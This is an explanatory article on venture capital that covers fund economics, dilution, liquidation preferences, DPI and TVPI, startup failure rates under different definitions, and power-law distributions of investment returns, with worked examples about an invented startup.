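# How often AI startups fail, and how venture investors reason about a few large winners

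## What does a venture investor buy, and what counts as failure?

Venture capital finances young companies that have little revenue and nothing to pledge against a bank loan. Investors pay cash for new shares, usually a minority stake, and profit only if someone later pays more for those shares. Most of these investments lose money and a few return many times their cost, so people often quote startup failure rates, frequently without defining failure. The latest such figures are for generative-AI startups, meaning companies built or rebuilt around large language and image models after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Some train their own models, and many more sell products that run on other companies' models.

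### How a fund works

Venture capitalists mostly invest other people's money. A venture firm raises a fund, legally a limited partnership, and chooses its investments as the general partner. The limited partners, such as pension funds, university endowments and wealthy families, supply the money and take no part in day-to-day decisions. A fund typically lasts ten years, with optional extensions of a year or two, according to the *Yearbook* (2026) of the NVCA, the American venture industry's trade association. The firm makes new investments in the first two to four years (NYU Entrepreneurial Institute, 2025) and spends the rest of the term supporting companies and selling its stakes in them.

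Fund managers collect the money that limited partners have committed in installments, as they find investments. A limited partner who misses a call for money can forfeit its existing share of the fund. The ten-year limit has also become flexible. NVCA quotes an investor at the J. Paul Getty Trust who still holds funds that are 15, 18 and even 20 years old.

The managers usually earn "2 and 20", meaning a yearly fee of 2% of the committed money and 20% of the profit, called carried interest or carry. On a $100 million fund, the fee is $2 million a year. If it stayed at that level for ten years, it would total $20 million and leave $80 million to invest. The companies would then have to return 1.25 times what the fund invested before the limited partners broke even, so the limited partners could lose money even if the investments made a profit. Carta's *A guide to the limited partnership agreement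 (LPA)* notes that many funds cut the fee once the main investing period ends, so the total is often smaller. If a fund turns $100 million into $300 million, the managers keep about $40 million of the $200 million profit as carry, and the limited partners receive about $260 million.

### Rounds, valuation and dilution

Startups raise money in stages. A seed round pays for a first product and the first few hires. A Series A follows when the product is on the market and some customers want it. Series B and C pay for expansion, and later rounds fund large companies that have not yet listed on a stock exchange. These labels are less informative than they used to be. According to NVCA, the median value of a company at its seed round, before the new money, rose from $9 million in 2021 to $16 million in 2025.

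Suppose a company called Tallybird makes bookkeeping software, and its founders and staff own all of it. In its seed round, investors agree that the company is worth $16 million before their investment (the pre-money valuation) and put in $4 million. The post-money valuation is the sum of the two, $20 million, so the seed investors own 4/20, or 20%. Eighteen months later, Tallybird raises a Series A of $16 million at a pre-money valuation of $48 million. The post-money valuation is now $64 million, so the new investors own 25%.

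Their shares are newly issued, so everyone else's percentage shrinks by a quarter, which is called dilution. The seed investors fall from 20% to 15%, and the founders and staff from 80% to 60%. Nobody has lost money, since 15% of $64 million is $9.6 million, well above the $4 million the seed investors paid. Many funds hold back cash so they can buy enough new shares in later rounds to keep their percentage up.

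A post-money valuation assumes that every share in a company is worth as much as the ones the newest investors bought. A few investors paid $16 million for a quarter of Tallybird, so its post-money valuation is $64 million, although nobody has offered that much for the whole company. The other shares are usually worth less, because the newest investors' shares come with better rights. Research by Gornall and Strebulaev, which NVCA cites, found that post-money valuations overstate fair value by about 50% for this reason.

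### Exits, and who gets paid first

An exit is when an investor's stake turns back into money or proves worthless. The company may list its shares on a stock exchange, sell itself to another company, or close. Acquisitions far outnumber listings. In 2025, NVCA counted 1,463 exits of American venture-backed companies, not including closures. Of these, 1,396 were acquisitions and 49 were listings. Investors can sometimes sell their shares to other investors before an exit.

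A startup recorded as "acquired" may have succeeded or failed. Fewer than one in seven of the 2025 acquisitions had a public price, and NVCA suspects that most of the rest were distressed sales and acquihires, purchases made mainly to hire a startup's team. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Startup Failure* (2023) lists the common alternatives to bankruptcy as sales, acquihires and assignments for the benefit of creditors, in which a third party takes over the assets, sells them and pays the debts. Startups in trouble have good reason to choose these alternatives, which are cheap, quick and do little damage to reputations. A count of bankruptcies will miss most of these endings.

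How much venture investors receive from a sale depends on their liquidation preference. They hold preferred stock, which entitles them to a set sum before founders and employees, who hold common stock, receive anything. The law firm WilmerHale describes the standard form as "1x non-participating", which lets an investor either take back the original investment or convert to common stock and take a percentage of the proceeds, whichever is larger. With participating shares, the investor gets the original investment back plus a percentage of the remainder.

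Tallybird has raised $20 million on the standard terms. The table shows the payouts at three sale prices, ignoring debts and sale costs and assuming that the two groups of investors rank equally and share any shortfall in proportion to what they invested.

| Sale price | Seed investors (paid $4M) | Series A investors (paid $16M) | Founders and staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15M | $3M | $12M | Nothing |
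| $30M | $4M | $16M | $10M |
| $100M | $15M | $25M | $60M |

If the company sells for $15 million, the investors' liquidation preference takes the whole price and leaves nothing for the founders and staff, who own 60% of the company. At $100 million the preference has no effect, because every investor makes more by converting to common stock. The Series A investors make more by converting only if the price is above $64 million, the post-money valuation at which they invested.

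The order in which investors are paid also matters. Preferred stockholders usually rank equally, according to Holloway's *Liquidation Preference*, but in some companies the most recent investors are paid first. In that case, a $15 million sale of Tallybird would pay the Series A investors $15 million of their $16 million, and the seed investors would receive nothing.

### Multiples, DPI and TVPI

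Investors express a result as a multiple: the money returned, or the value still held, divided by the money invested. At 1x they have their money back. A fund reports two multiples to its limited partners. DPI, distributions to paid-in capital, divides the cash the fund has paid back by the cash that the limited partners have paid in. TVPI, total value to paid-in capital, adds an estimate of what the fund's remaining holdings are worth:

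TVPI = (cash paid back + estimated value of remaining holdings) ÷ cash paid in

Carta's *Total value to paid-in capital (TVPI) in private equity and venture capital* gives the example of a fund whose limited partners have paid in $100 million and received $60 million, and which still owns stakes worth an estimated $90 million. Its TVPI is 1.5x and its DPI is 0.6x. Once a fund has sold everything and paid out the proceeds, the two figures are equal.

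Until then they can differ widely, and the estimates can prove wrong. A seed fund that valued its Tallybird stake at the Series A price would report 2.4x on it, but would collect only 0.75x if the company then sold for $15 million. In real funds, this gap lasts for years. Among funds that began in 2017, the median TVPI was 1.89x at the end of 2025, according to Carta's *Q4 2025 VC Fund Performance*. Carta reports that the median DPI for the same group was still only 0.37x in the second quarter of 2026, so after more than eight years the typical fund had paid back well under half of the cash it had taken, despite its gains on paper.

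Analysts compare a fund only with others of the same vintage, the year they began investing. Young funds nearly always look bad because fees and early losses arrive before gains. Prices also vary from year to year. NVCA reports that funds of the 2010 to 2016 vintages had reached a TVPI of about 2.0x by their sixth year, while the 2019 vintage stood at roughly 1.3x.

### Base rates and reference classes

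A traveler wants to estimate the chance that tomorrow's evening flight will arrive late. If 30 of the last 100 evening flights on that route were late, the base rate is 30%, a sensible starting estimate before checking the weather. Those 100 flights are the reference class, the group used to calculate the rate. The traveler could instead use all flights from the airport, which would give thousands of cases, but most would not be much like tomorrow's flight. The same route's December flights might be much more similar, but there may be only eight of them. No rule determines the right class, and different choices give different rates.

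The same difficulty arises with a new AI startup, which belongs to the class of all new businesses (including restaurants), the class of venture-backed companies, and the class of software companies that raised a seed round in a boom. A startup's estimated chance of failure also depends greatly on what counts as failure, just as the traveler's chance of being late depends on whether "late" means five minutes or an hour.

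### Five meanings of failure

People usually say a startup has failed when it closes. Investors care more about their money, so they may count a company as a failure when they lose everything, or when they get back less than they invested (less than 1x). The second threshold varies slightly between sources. Cambridge Associates, an investment firm whose figures Fortune (2017) reported, counts a return of 1x or less as a failure, which includes investments that exactly break even.

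Founders judge the outcome differently, by whether their shares pay them anything at the exit. Hall and Woodward (2010) found that almost three-quarters of venture-backed entrepreneurs received nothing at that point, though they had drawn below-market salaries in the meantime.

The strictest definition of failure is missing the investment's target return. *In re Trados Incorporated Shareholder Litigation* (Laster, 2013), a ruling on a dispute over the sale of a startup, notes that venture investors usually want ten times their money within five years, or about 58% a year. Limited partners ask for much less from a fund as a whole. The venture firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) says that many of them look for five to eight percentage points a year above a stock index, which would mean 12% to 15% if the index returned 7%. Managers aim much higher for each company because they expect to write off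 many of them and need the winners to cover the losses.

Here is how Tallybird fares on each meaning at two of the prices above, with its investors ranking equally.

| Meaning of failure | Sold for $15M | Sold for $100M |
|---|---|---|
| The company closes | No | No |
| Investors lose everything | No | No |
| Investors get back less than 1x | Yes (0.75x) | No |
| The founders receive nothing | Yes | No |
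| The investment misses a 10x target | Yes | Yes (3.75x for seed, about 1.6x for Series A) |

If Tallybird sells for $15 million, its investors lose a quarter of their money and its founders earn nothing from their shares. The company has not closed, however, and the buyer may keep the software running and the staff employed, while a press release may present the sale as a success.

Trados, the company in Laster's case, had a similar outcome. It made translation software, and its revenue rose from $11.3 million in 1999 to $24.8 million in 2003, though it was still losing money. In 2005 a competitor, SDL, bought it for $60 million. Managers received the first $7.8 million through a bonus plan, the preferred stockholders received the remaining $52.2 million, and the common stockholders received nothing. One of the founders received about $1.09 million through the bonus plan, so a founder can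 be paid even when the common stock is worthless. The investors as a group may not have lost money either, because the $57.9 million they were owed included unpaid dividends of 8% a year on top of what they originally paid.

A common stockholder sued, arguing that the board should have kept the company going. Laster found that the directors had followed an unfair process but that the price was fair, because under the company's business plan the common stock had been worth nothing before the sale. He also explained why investors and founders can want different things, using an example from the law professors Brian Broughman and Jesse Fried. In the example, a startup owes $50 million to the investors who hold its preferred stock. Within a year it will be worth either $90 million or nothing, with even odds, and a buyer offers $45 million today. If the company sells, the investors get the whole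 $45 million and the common stockholders get nothing. If it waits, the investors get an average of $25 million and the common stockholders an average of $20 million. Investors who control the board therefore have a strong reason to sell.

Investors may also want to sell a healthy company. If a business survives, or even makes a profit, but doesn't grow enough to attract a good price, investors call it a "zombie" or one of the "living dead". Laster cites research showing that venture firms routinely get rid of such companies because the partners' time is worth more elsewhere. A zombie has failed only by the investors' target, which very few companies meet. *The Venture Capital Secret* (2016) reports that 30% to 40% of high-potential American startups fail if failure means that investors lose all their money, and more than 95% fail if it means falling short of the projected return. The article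 covers research by Shikhar Ghosh, who studied more than 2,000 venture-backed companies.

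## How often have venture-backed startups failed?

Published startup failure rates range from 4% to more than 95%. Most of the spread comes from what researchers counted as failure, which companies they included and how long they tracked them. Tom Eisenmann, a Harvard Business School professor who wrote a book about startup failure, told Stanford eCorner (2021) that people put the rate at two thirds, three quarters or 90%.

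### New businesses of every kind

The broadest comparison group is all new American businesses. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, 79.6% of private-sector establishments that opened in March 2013 were still operating a year later, 50.6% after five years and 34.7% after ten. The five-year survival rate is fairly stable. Axios (2025) reports 51.6% for businesses that opened in the year to March 2019, even though their first five years included the pandemic.

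An establishment is a single place of work, so the official data count a coffee chain's new branch as a birth. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Business Employment Dynamics Frequently Asked Questions*, an establishment's age runs from the quarter in which it first reports having employees, so two founders working unpaid on a prototype do not appear in the data.

Restaurants do not fail unusually often, although they are the usual example of a risky business. In accommodation and food services, 38.2% of the establishments opened in 2013 lasted ten years, slightly more than the average. In the information sector, which includes software publishing, only 29.1% did. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *New business establishments* (2005) shows a similar pattern for firms born in 1998, with survival close to average in leisure and hospitality and lowest in information.

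Restaurants are also a poor guide to how long venture-backed startups survive, because a restaurant has to pay its rent and wages from what its customers spend, and soon closes if it can't. A startup that has just raised $4 million can go two years with hardly any customers. The table compares the official survival rates with survival rates from Carta, an ownership-software company, for startups that have raised a seed round.

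| Still operating | After 2 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|
| All new establishments (born 2013) | 68.9% | 55.3% |
| Accommodation and food services | 72.5% | 60.3% |
| Information | 63.5% | 49.5% |
| Startups after a seed round | 90% | 78% |

The comparison makes the startups look slightly better than it should. They are tracked from their seed round, by which time many weaker startups have already given up, while the official statistics track businesses from their first employee.

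Survival also means different things in the two groups. A restaurant that lasts ten years has probably earned its owner a living, while investors in a startup that lasts ten years without being sold or going public have usually received nothing.

### Startups with venture money close slowly

Companies use Carta's software to record who owns their shares, so Carta's analysts can follow those that raised seed rounds in a given quarter. The survival figures above come from Walker (2025), *Once You Take VC Money You Are Building for Many Years*. After two years, 10% of the startups had closed, about 25% had reached a Series A, and roughly two thirds had done neither. After four years, 22% had closed, around 45% had raised another round, and around 30% were still operating on their seed money or revenue. Closures also depend on the economy. The sudden drop in funding at the start of the pandemic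 hit startups that had just raised their seed rounds, although overall funding soon recovered.

Shikhar Ghosh, the Harvard researcher whose results appear in *The Venture Capital Secret*, described the same delay. He said companies without venture backing fail more often in their first four years, typically because they can't afford to continue when the business model doesn't work. Venture-backed companies tend to fail after the fourth year, once investors stop putting money in.

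Investors get an earlier signal from the graduation rate, the share of startups that raise the next round within a given time. In *Most Seed Startups Never Reach Series A Data Shows*, Walker (2026) tracked 12,249 seed rounds from the start of 2018 to the third quarter of 2025. Of the startups that raised seed money in the last quarter of 2019, 32.6% had a Series A within two years. No group since the third quarter of 2021 has reached 30%, although the youngest groups still have time to catch up. A startup that doesn't graduate hasn't necessarily failed, since some founders choose to grow on revenue instead of raising again. Walker doubts that enough founders do this to explain the decline.

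Because startups take so long to fail, an early count finds few failures. *The Venture Capital Secret* includes figures from the data service Dow Jones VentureSource on 6,613 American companies that first raised venture money between 2006 and 2011. By 2012, only 4% had gone out of business. Another 11% had been acquired or gone public, and 84% were still private and independent. The 4% mostly reflects how young the companies were, so it can't serve as a failure rate. Statisticians call this problem right-censoring, which means the data were collected before many of the final outcomes had happened.

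### How often investors lose money

Ghosh's best-known figure is that about three quarters of American venture-backed companies do not return their investors' capital. He studied more than 2,000 companies that had raised venture money, generally at least $1 million, between 2004 and 2010. He also got similar results for companies funded from 2000 to 2010 when he examined venture firms' portfolios and interviewed people at startups.

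The industry's figures at the time were much lower. The NVCA estimated that 25% to 30% of venture-backed businesses failed. A common rule of thumb was that out of ten startups, three or four fail completely, three or four return the original investment, and one or two do very well. Ghosh's estimate that investors lose everything in 30% to 40% of cases matches the first part of this rule, but he disagreed about the middle group. If three quarters of companies return less than 1x and 30% to 40% return nothing, then another 35% to 45% return only part of the investment, so most of the companies that supposedly break even also lose money.

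The European Investment Fund, a European Union body that backs venture funds, found a split very close to Ghosh's when it reviewed its portfolio companies. It had 709 complete write-offs (34%), 829 unprofitable sales (40%) and 527 profitable ones (26%), according to *Dilution vs. Risk Taking* (Azevedo, Scheuer and colleagues, 2025), a study of how taxes affect startup founders.

His figure of more than 95% uses a much looser definition of failure, under which a company fails if it misses its projections, such as a revenue growth rate or a date for breaking even on cash. A company that breaks even a year later than projected has therefore failed, even if it later earns its investors a large return.

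Ghosh's three-quarters figure also has a weakness, because it depends on how he treated companies that were still running. According to the VentureSource count, many companies funded between 2004 and 2010 were still running in 2012. Counting them as losses would raise the rate.

The investment firm Cambridge Associates found a lower failure rate in a much larger sample, tracking venture investments in 27,259 startups between 1990 and 2010. *Conventional Wisdom Says 90% of Startups Fail. Data Says Otherwise* (Griffith, 2017) reports that the rate peaked at 79% around the dot-com crash of 2000 and has not risen above 60% since 2001.

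For the years when the two samples overlap, Ghosh's failure rate is about 75% and Cambridge Associates' is at most 60%. The definitions cannot explain the difference, because Cambridge Associates counts investments that exactly break even as failures, which should make its rate slightly higher than Ghosh's. The difference must come from which companies each sample contains and how each treats companies whose outcomes are not yet known. Cambridge Associates gets much of its data from fund managers, who estimate the value of companies they have not yet sold. If its count uses those estimates, some of the investments it recorded as gains may have become losses later.

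### Counting by company, by round or by dollar

A third set of figures comes from the venture firm Correlation Ventures. *Venture Outcomes are Even More Skewed Than You Think* (Levine, 2014) reported the firm's first count, which covered more than 21,000 financings from 2004 to 2013. Of these, 65% returned less than the amount invested. Levine, a venture investor, had been using the rule that a third of investments fail, a third return the money and a third do well, so the share that lost money was about twice what the rule implied.

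Correlation repeated the exercise in 2019. Levine reports in *The Markets Are Great . . . but Venture Outcomes Haven't Changed Much* that almost two thirds of financings in the preceding decade had lost money, and that these accounted for more than half of the dollars invested. Results were better in Correlation's 2023 update, where nearly half of the financings in the previous decade had lost money, accounting for 37% of the dollars. The very high prices that buyers and stock markets paid for startups in 2020 and 2021 probably explain part of the improvement.

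These are counts of financings, and Correlation confirmed to Levine that it had no breakdown by company. A startup that raises five rounds appears five times, while one that shuts down after its seed round appears once. To see how much this matters, suppose ten startups each raise a $2 million seed round. Six shut down, and the other four each raise a $10 million Series A. Two of those four shut down, and the last two each raise a $40 million Series B and sell at a profit for everyone.

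| Round | Startups that raise it | Amount each | Rounds that lose money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 10 | $2M | 8 |
| Series A | 4 | $10M | 2 |
| Series B | 2 | $40M | 0 |

Eight of the ten startups failed (80%). Ten of their 16 financings lost money (62.5%), and those ten rounds accounted for $36 million of the $140 million invested (26%). The percentages differ because startups that fail early raise few rounds, and small ones, so they make up a smaller share of financings than of companies, and a still smaller share of dollars.

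However, a loss ratio by dollars can be higher than the share of money lost, because it counts every dollar in a round that returned less than 1x, even if most of the money came back. When Tallybird, the invented bookkeeping startup from the previous section, sells for $15 million, the ratio counts all $20 million of its funding, although investors lost only $5 million.

In the example, the loss ratio falls from 80% at seed to 50% at Series A and zero at Series B. Real ratios also fall, though not to zero. The main reason is that each round filters out companies. By Series B, most startups whose product didn't work or found no customers have closed, and investors can look at several years of revenue before they decide. They also wait less time for an exit, so less can go wrong. And their liquidation preference protects them in a mediocre sale, especially if the newest investors are paid first.

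Even unicorns, startups valued at $1 billion or more, sometimes close or lose that valuation. *What percent of unicorns fail?* (Shen, 2021) reports figures from Ali Tamaseb, a partner at the venture firm DCVC, who studied about 200 unicorns. Of the startups founded from 2005 to 2018 that had become unicorns by the end of 2018, 16.9% had closed or fallen below $1 billion by 2021. Tamaseb expected the share to rise as the companies aged.

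This is not a loss ratio, though. A company can fall from $5 billion to $2 billion and remain a unicorn, while investors who bought at $5 billion lose more than half their money on paper. If it goes public at $2 billion, their preferred stock normally converts to common stock, and their liquidation preference no longer protects them. Another company might fall to $800 million, which counts as a failure here, and still return its first investors 50 times their money. Late investors lose less often, but they pay much more for their shares, so they have less to gain.

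### How often founders get nothing

Azevedo and colleagues built the largest of these datasets. They started with PitchBook, a commercial database intended to cover every venture-funded company in the United States, and filled gaps from four other sources. The July 2026 version of their paper covers 157,669 companies founded between 1987 and 2025, with 248,454 founders. They sort the companies by how they ended.

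| Outcome | Companies |
|---|---|
| Listed on a stock exchange | 2,669 |
| Acquired or merged | 22,640 |
| Confirmed shutdown | 33,206 |
| Inferred shutdown | 24,054 |
| Still going | 75,100 |

An inferred shutdown is a company with no recorded exit and no funding for at least five years. Guessing that such a company has closed is reasonable for most startups, but it will misclassify some profitable companies that stopped needing investors.

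This table gives four possible closure rates. Confirmed shutdowns are 21% of all companies, and including inferred shutdowns raises that to 36%. Excluding companies that are still going raises the rate to 69%, or to 57% if inferred shutdowns are also excluded. Azevedo and colleagues use the 69% rate, so in their data 31% of finished companies ended with some value.

To find out what the founders received, they calculated how each funding round diluted them. They assume that founders begin with 80% of the company, because friends, family and individual backers often own some of it before the first venture round. Each round then shrinks the founders' share:

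share after the round = share before × (pre-money valuation ÷ post-money valuation)

For Tallybird, the seed round would reduce the founders' stake from 80% to 64% (multiplying by 16/20), and the Series A would reduce it to 48% (multiplying by 48/64). The full calculation also accounts for liquidation preferences and for clauses that give earlier investors extra shares if the company later raises money at a lower price. These terms can leave the founders with nothing even when the company sells or goes public. Founders received nothing in 19% of such exits.

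In 81% of companies, the founders as a group got nothing. Most of these companies had shut down, and in the rest the investors took everything.

Individual founders did even worse, because some left before the exit. Azevedo and colleagues examined the ownership tables that 1,300 companies filed before going public and found no shares listed for 39% of the founders. They applied the same rate to acquisitions. The founders as a group receive something in 19% of companies, and 61% of individual founders still hold shares, so about 12% of individual founders receive anything (0.19 × 0.61).

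The 81% figure is more reliable than the 88%, which assumes that every founder missing from an ownership table made nothing. Azevedo and colleagues acknowledge that some of these founders did make money. For instance, most of Facebook's five founders had left before it went public, but all five became wealthy. Founders may also have sold shares privately or not been covered by the disclosure rules.

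Neither number is a loss ratio for investors. If Tallybird sold for $20 million, for example, its founders would get nothing but its investors would break even.

### Why the newer estimate is worse

Hall and Woodward studied data on 22,004 companies from 1987 to 2008 and found that almost three quarters of venture-backed founders received nothing. Azevedo and colleagues modeled their work on this study. In their newer sample, 31% of finished companies ended with some value, compared with half in Hall and Woodward's.

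The average payoff fell even more. Azevedo and colleagues express it as the expected value of a founder's shares per year of work, in 2025 dollars. Hall and Woodward's results imply about $2.4 million a year, and the newer data give about $350,000.

The estimates differ partly because the newer data include later startups, which have done worse so far. If Azevedo and colleagues use only companies founded from 1987 to 2008, their estimate doubles to about $708,000 a year. That is still less than a third of the older figure for the same period, so most of the gap must have some other cause.

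Azevedo and colleagues think the older databases missed many failures. For the same years, their dataset has 34,356 companies, over 50% more than Hall and Woodward's. One of its sources, CB Insights, now owns the data Hall and Woodward used, so the new dataset largely adds to the old records. The records for the earliest companies also look suspiciously good. Startups founded before 1995 have much higher average exit values than later ones that exited at the same age, and the difference continues long after the dot-com crash, so the bubble doesn't seem to explain all of it. Before services like PitchBook, which began in 2007, an unsuccessful startup could easily disappear without anyone recording it.

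Inferring shutdowns is unlikely to be the explanation. Hall and Woodward inferred more than half of their shutdowns (4,220 inferred, 3,352 confirmed), and Azevedo and colleagues inferred 42% of theirs.

### What the data still miss

Better coverage has not removed the bias. PitchBook learns about companies from public filings, interviews and news reports, all of which favor companies that are doing well. A startup that raised $500,000 from a small fund and closed after a year may never appear in the data. Azevedo and colleagues therefore think even their 31% is probably too high. All of these counts start with companies that investors funded, so they leave out startups that looked for venture money, found none and gave up. Someone estimating the odds for a new idea that no one has funded yet needs a different base rate, which is probably worse.

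Valuations are also missing for many deals. Azevedo and colleagues collected 288,021 funding deals for the companies that had ended. They had both the size and the valuation for 44% of these deals and estimated the valuation for another 29%. They had to leave the remaining 27% out of the dilution calculation, which makes the founders' shares look larger than they were.

When Azevedo and colleagues cannot find or estimate an acquisition's price, they use the company's last valuation from before the sale. Suppose Tallybird sold for $15 million and did not disclose the price. This method would record a $64 million exit and credit the founders with about $31 million before tax, even though they got nothing. Companies have more reason to announce a high price than a low one, so this method probably overstates how well founders did.

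The largest uncertainty is about the 75,100 companies that have not ended, which make up nearly half of the startups in the largest dataset and are left out of the 81% figure. If they were included, the share of companies whose founders got nothing would drop to about 42% if the founders of every one of them eventually received something, and rise to 90% if none did. Neither extreme is plausible.

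Startups may take a long time to reach an outcome, whether they close, sell or list. Companies in the data that have reached one lasted 8.1 years on average, but this average leaves out slower companies that are still operating. After correcting for this, Azevedo and colleagues estimate that 6.2% of startups reach an outcome each year, which implies an average life of about 16 years. At that pace, slightly more than half of a group of startups would still have no outcome after ten years, the standard length of a venture fund. Some of these will sell for a great deal, and others will never repay their investors. An investor will therefore underestimate the failure rate by counting them all as successes, or overestimate it by counting them all as failures.

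### The rates by meaning of failure

The table sorts the figures by what each source counted as failure. All are for the United States except those from the European Investment Fund.

| Meaning of failure | Source | Group | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company closes | Bureau of Labor Statistics | All new establishments, born 2013 | 49% within 5 years, 65% within 10 |
| | Walker (Carta) | Startups after a seed round | 10% within 2 years, 22% within 4 |
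| | Azevedo and colleagues | Venture-funded companies founded 1987–2025 | 36% of all, 69% of those that have ended |
| Investors lose everything | Ghosh, in *The Venture Capital Secret* | High-potential startups | 30–40% |
| | European Investment Fund, in Azevedo and colleagues | The fund's portfolio companies | 34% |
| Investors get back less than 1x | Ghosh, in *The Venture Capital Secret* | Companies funded 2004–2010 | About 75% |
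| | Cambridge Associates, in Griffith (includes exactly 1x) | 27,259 startups, 1990–2010 | Peak of 79%, no more than 60% since 2001 |
| | Correlation Ventures, in Levine | Financings, 2004–2013 | 65% |
| | Correlation Ventures, 2023 update | Financings in the previous decade | Nearly half (37% of dollars) |
| | European Investment Fund, in Azevedo and colleagues | The fund's portfolio companies | 74% |
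| Founders receive nothing | Hall and Woodward | Founders of companies from 1987–2008 | Almost 75% |
| | Azevedo and colleagues | Companies founded 1987–2025 that have ended | 81% of companies, 88% of founders |
| The company misses its projections | Ghosh, in *The Venture Capital Secret* | Startups in his research | More than 95% |

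## How unequal are the returns, and what does a power law mean here?

A loss ratio counts the investments that lose money but leaves out how much the others make. In 1999 the venture firms Sequoia Capital and Kleiner Perkins each put $12.5 million into Google, then a newcomer in a crowded market for search engines. *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation* (Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2014) reports that Sequoia's stake was worth over $4 billion, or 320 times its cost, by the time the firm sold it in 2005. If an investor had put equal amounts into Google and 99 other startups, and those 99 had returned 1x on average, the portfolio would have returned about 4.2x with Google and 1x without it.

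### How much comes from the biggest winners

Kerr and colleagues examined American startups that raised their first early-stage round between 1985 and 2009. About 55% ended at a loss, while the 6% that returned more than five times the money invested in them produced about half of all the money returned. Many sale prices were missing, so the researchers assumed that undisclosed acquisitions returned 1.5 times the money invested, and that startups with no new funding for three years returned a quarter of it. Other plausible assumptions gave similar results.

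Kerr and colleagues found a similar pattern in the results they obtained from one large, successful venture firm that had invested more than $1 billion over a decade. About 60% of its investments lost money, and 10% returned more than five times the money invested. Kerr and colleagues also cite figures for eleven early-stage firms, where 64% of investments lost money and the best 8% generated about 60% of the money returned.

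Correlation Ventures measured profits instead. In January 2024, it reported on its blog, *VC by the Numbers*, that 20% of the capital invested since the early 1990s had earned about 90% of the industry's profits, and 5% of the capital had earned 63%. These figures cover companies that had gone public, been sold or closed. For companies that went public, Correlation assumes that investors sold six to nine months after the listing, so the figures exclude any later rise in the share price.

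Shares of profit and shares of money returned are easy to confuse. A fund might make ten investments of $1 million each, of which one returns $20 million, three return $2 million each, and six return nothing. The big winner accounts for 77% of the $26 million returned. Its $19 million gain is 86% of the $22 million gained on the four winners, and 119% of the portfolio's $16 million net profit, which is smaller because it subtracts the $6 million lost on the other six investments.

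PitchBook gives a harsher distribution. In *AI, Megadeals, and the Making of a Concentrated Venture Market*, its analyst Kyle Stanford (2025) reports that around 80% of investments return between 0x and 1x the amount invested, and fewer than 5% return 20x or more. He warns that these figures come from a fairly diversified market and would probably change in a concentrated one. In the first nine months of 2025, the ten largest American deals took 38.9% of all the money invested.

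Correlation Ventures found that the lower the average return on investments made in a given year, the fewer winners there were and the larger each winner's share of the profits. By decade, the share of capital that earned 90% of the profits ranged from 17% to 23%, and it was lowest in the 2000s, a poor decade for venture investors. For example, if five equal winners earn all the profit in a good year, each has 20% of it, but if a bad year has only one winner, that company has 100%. An investor therefore can't conclude from a year's concentrated profits that that year's investments are doing well.

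### The Pareto tail

Investors call this pattern a power law. The standard version is the Pareto distribution:

P(X > x) = (m/x)^a, for any x above m

Here X is the return on one investment, m is the smallest return the formula covers, and a is the tail exponent. The chance that an investment returns more than x falls by the same factor each time x doubles. If m is 1x and a is 1.1, 7.9% of investments return more than 10x and 0.63% return more than 100x. Each tenfold step makes the outcome 12.6 times rarer, compared with 100 times rarer if a were 2.

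Extreme values are much rarer in most familiar quantities than in venture returns. American men average 5'10", and only about one in a billion is taller than 7'4", a height just a quarter above the average, according to Reaction Wheel's *Power Laws in Venture* (2015), an essay on a venture capital blog. In venture capital, some results are a hundred times the average.

The exponent also determines whether the distribution has a mean. Sort the outcomes into bands from 1x to 2x, 2x to 4x, 4x to 8x and so on. Outcomes in each band are twice as large as those in the band below, and 2^a times rarer. If a is 1, the two effects cancel, so every band adds the same amount to the mean. The bands never end, so the mean is infinite. If a is below 1, each band adds more than the last, and the mean is again infinite. Only when a is above 1 do the contributions shrink fast enough to give a finite total:

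mean = a × m ÷ (a − 1)

The variance measures how widely results spread around the mean. It depends on squared values, which quadruple from one band to the next, so it is finite only if a is above 2.

Any real portfolio has a finite average return, but if the underlying distribution has an infinite mean, that average tends to keep rising as the investor adds investments instead of settling. If the mean is finite but the variance is infinite, the average settles slowly and jumps whenever a huge winner arrives. The usual margins of error are then unreliable because they assume a finite variance.

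### The share held by the top fraction

The same formula gives the share of the total that goes to the top fraction p of cases, provided that a is above 1. First find the cutoff c that only a fraction p of cases exceed. Setting (m/c)^a equal to p gives:

c = m × p^(−1/a)

The cases above c also follow a Pareto distribution, with the same exponent and with c as their minimum. Their mean is therefore a × c ÷ (a − 1). Multiplying that by p gives their contribution to the overall mean, and dividing by the overall mean gives their share:

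share of the top p = p × c ÷ m = p^(1 − 1/a)

| Tail exponent a | Mean, as a multiple of the minimum | Share of the top 1% | Share of the top 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 21 | 80% | 93% |
| 1.1 | 11 | 66% | 86% |
| 1.3 | 4.3 | 35% | 69% |
| 2 | 2 | 10% | 45% |
| 3 | 1.5 | 5% | 34% |

An exponent of about 1.16 would give the well-known 80/20 rule, where a fifth of the cases have four fifths of the total.

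The founder payoffs in the previous section can be used to test the formula. Azevedo and colleagues estimate a tail exponent of 1.1 for what founders receive at exit, which makes these payoffs more unequal than American incomes or wealth. The formula can apply only to the 12% of founders who receive anything, so the top 1% of all founders are the top twelfth of those who are paid. Their predicted share of the total is (1/12)^(1 − 1/1.1), or about 80%. Azevedo and colleagues report 79%.

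The fit is worse for the next group, the top 2% of founders. They are the top sixth of those who are paid, so under a Pareto distribution they would get 85% of the money, but they get 89%. The other paid founders therefore get less than they would under that distribution. This is common because the formula describes the largest cases and often fails for smaller ones.

### Two exponents for the same tail

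Authors report the exponent in two ways, which can make similar estimates look very different. The formula above gives the chance of exceeding x. Many authors start instead from the density, which measures how thickly outcomes cluster around each value of x. The density is the slope of the first formula with its sign reversed, and taking the slope raises the exponent by one:

density at x = (a/m) × (m/x)^(a + 1)

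A density exponent of 2.05 is therefore a tail exponent of 1.05, close to the 1.1 for founders. A reader who mistook 2.05 for a tail exponent would calculate that the top 1% had about 9% of the total instead of 80%. The thresholds are also one higher on the density scale, so the mean is infinite at 2 or below and the variance at 3 or below.

Three other sources give density exponents. *Venture Capital Portfolio Construction* (Farina, Arpaia and colleagues, 2023), written at the venture firm Moonfire Ventures, is the source of the 2.05. In *What AngelList Data Says About Power-Law Returns In Venture Capital* (2020), Othman used 1,808 early investments made through AngelList, an online platform for startup investing. He fitted the curve only to investments that had gained value, and counted both paper and cash gains. Reaction Wheel lists 16 estimates for venture funds, private investors' returns,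 unicorn valuations and young companies' revenue growth.
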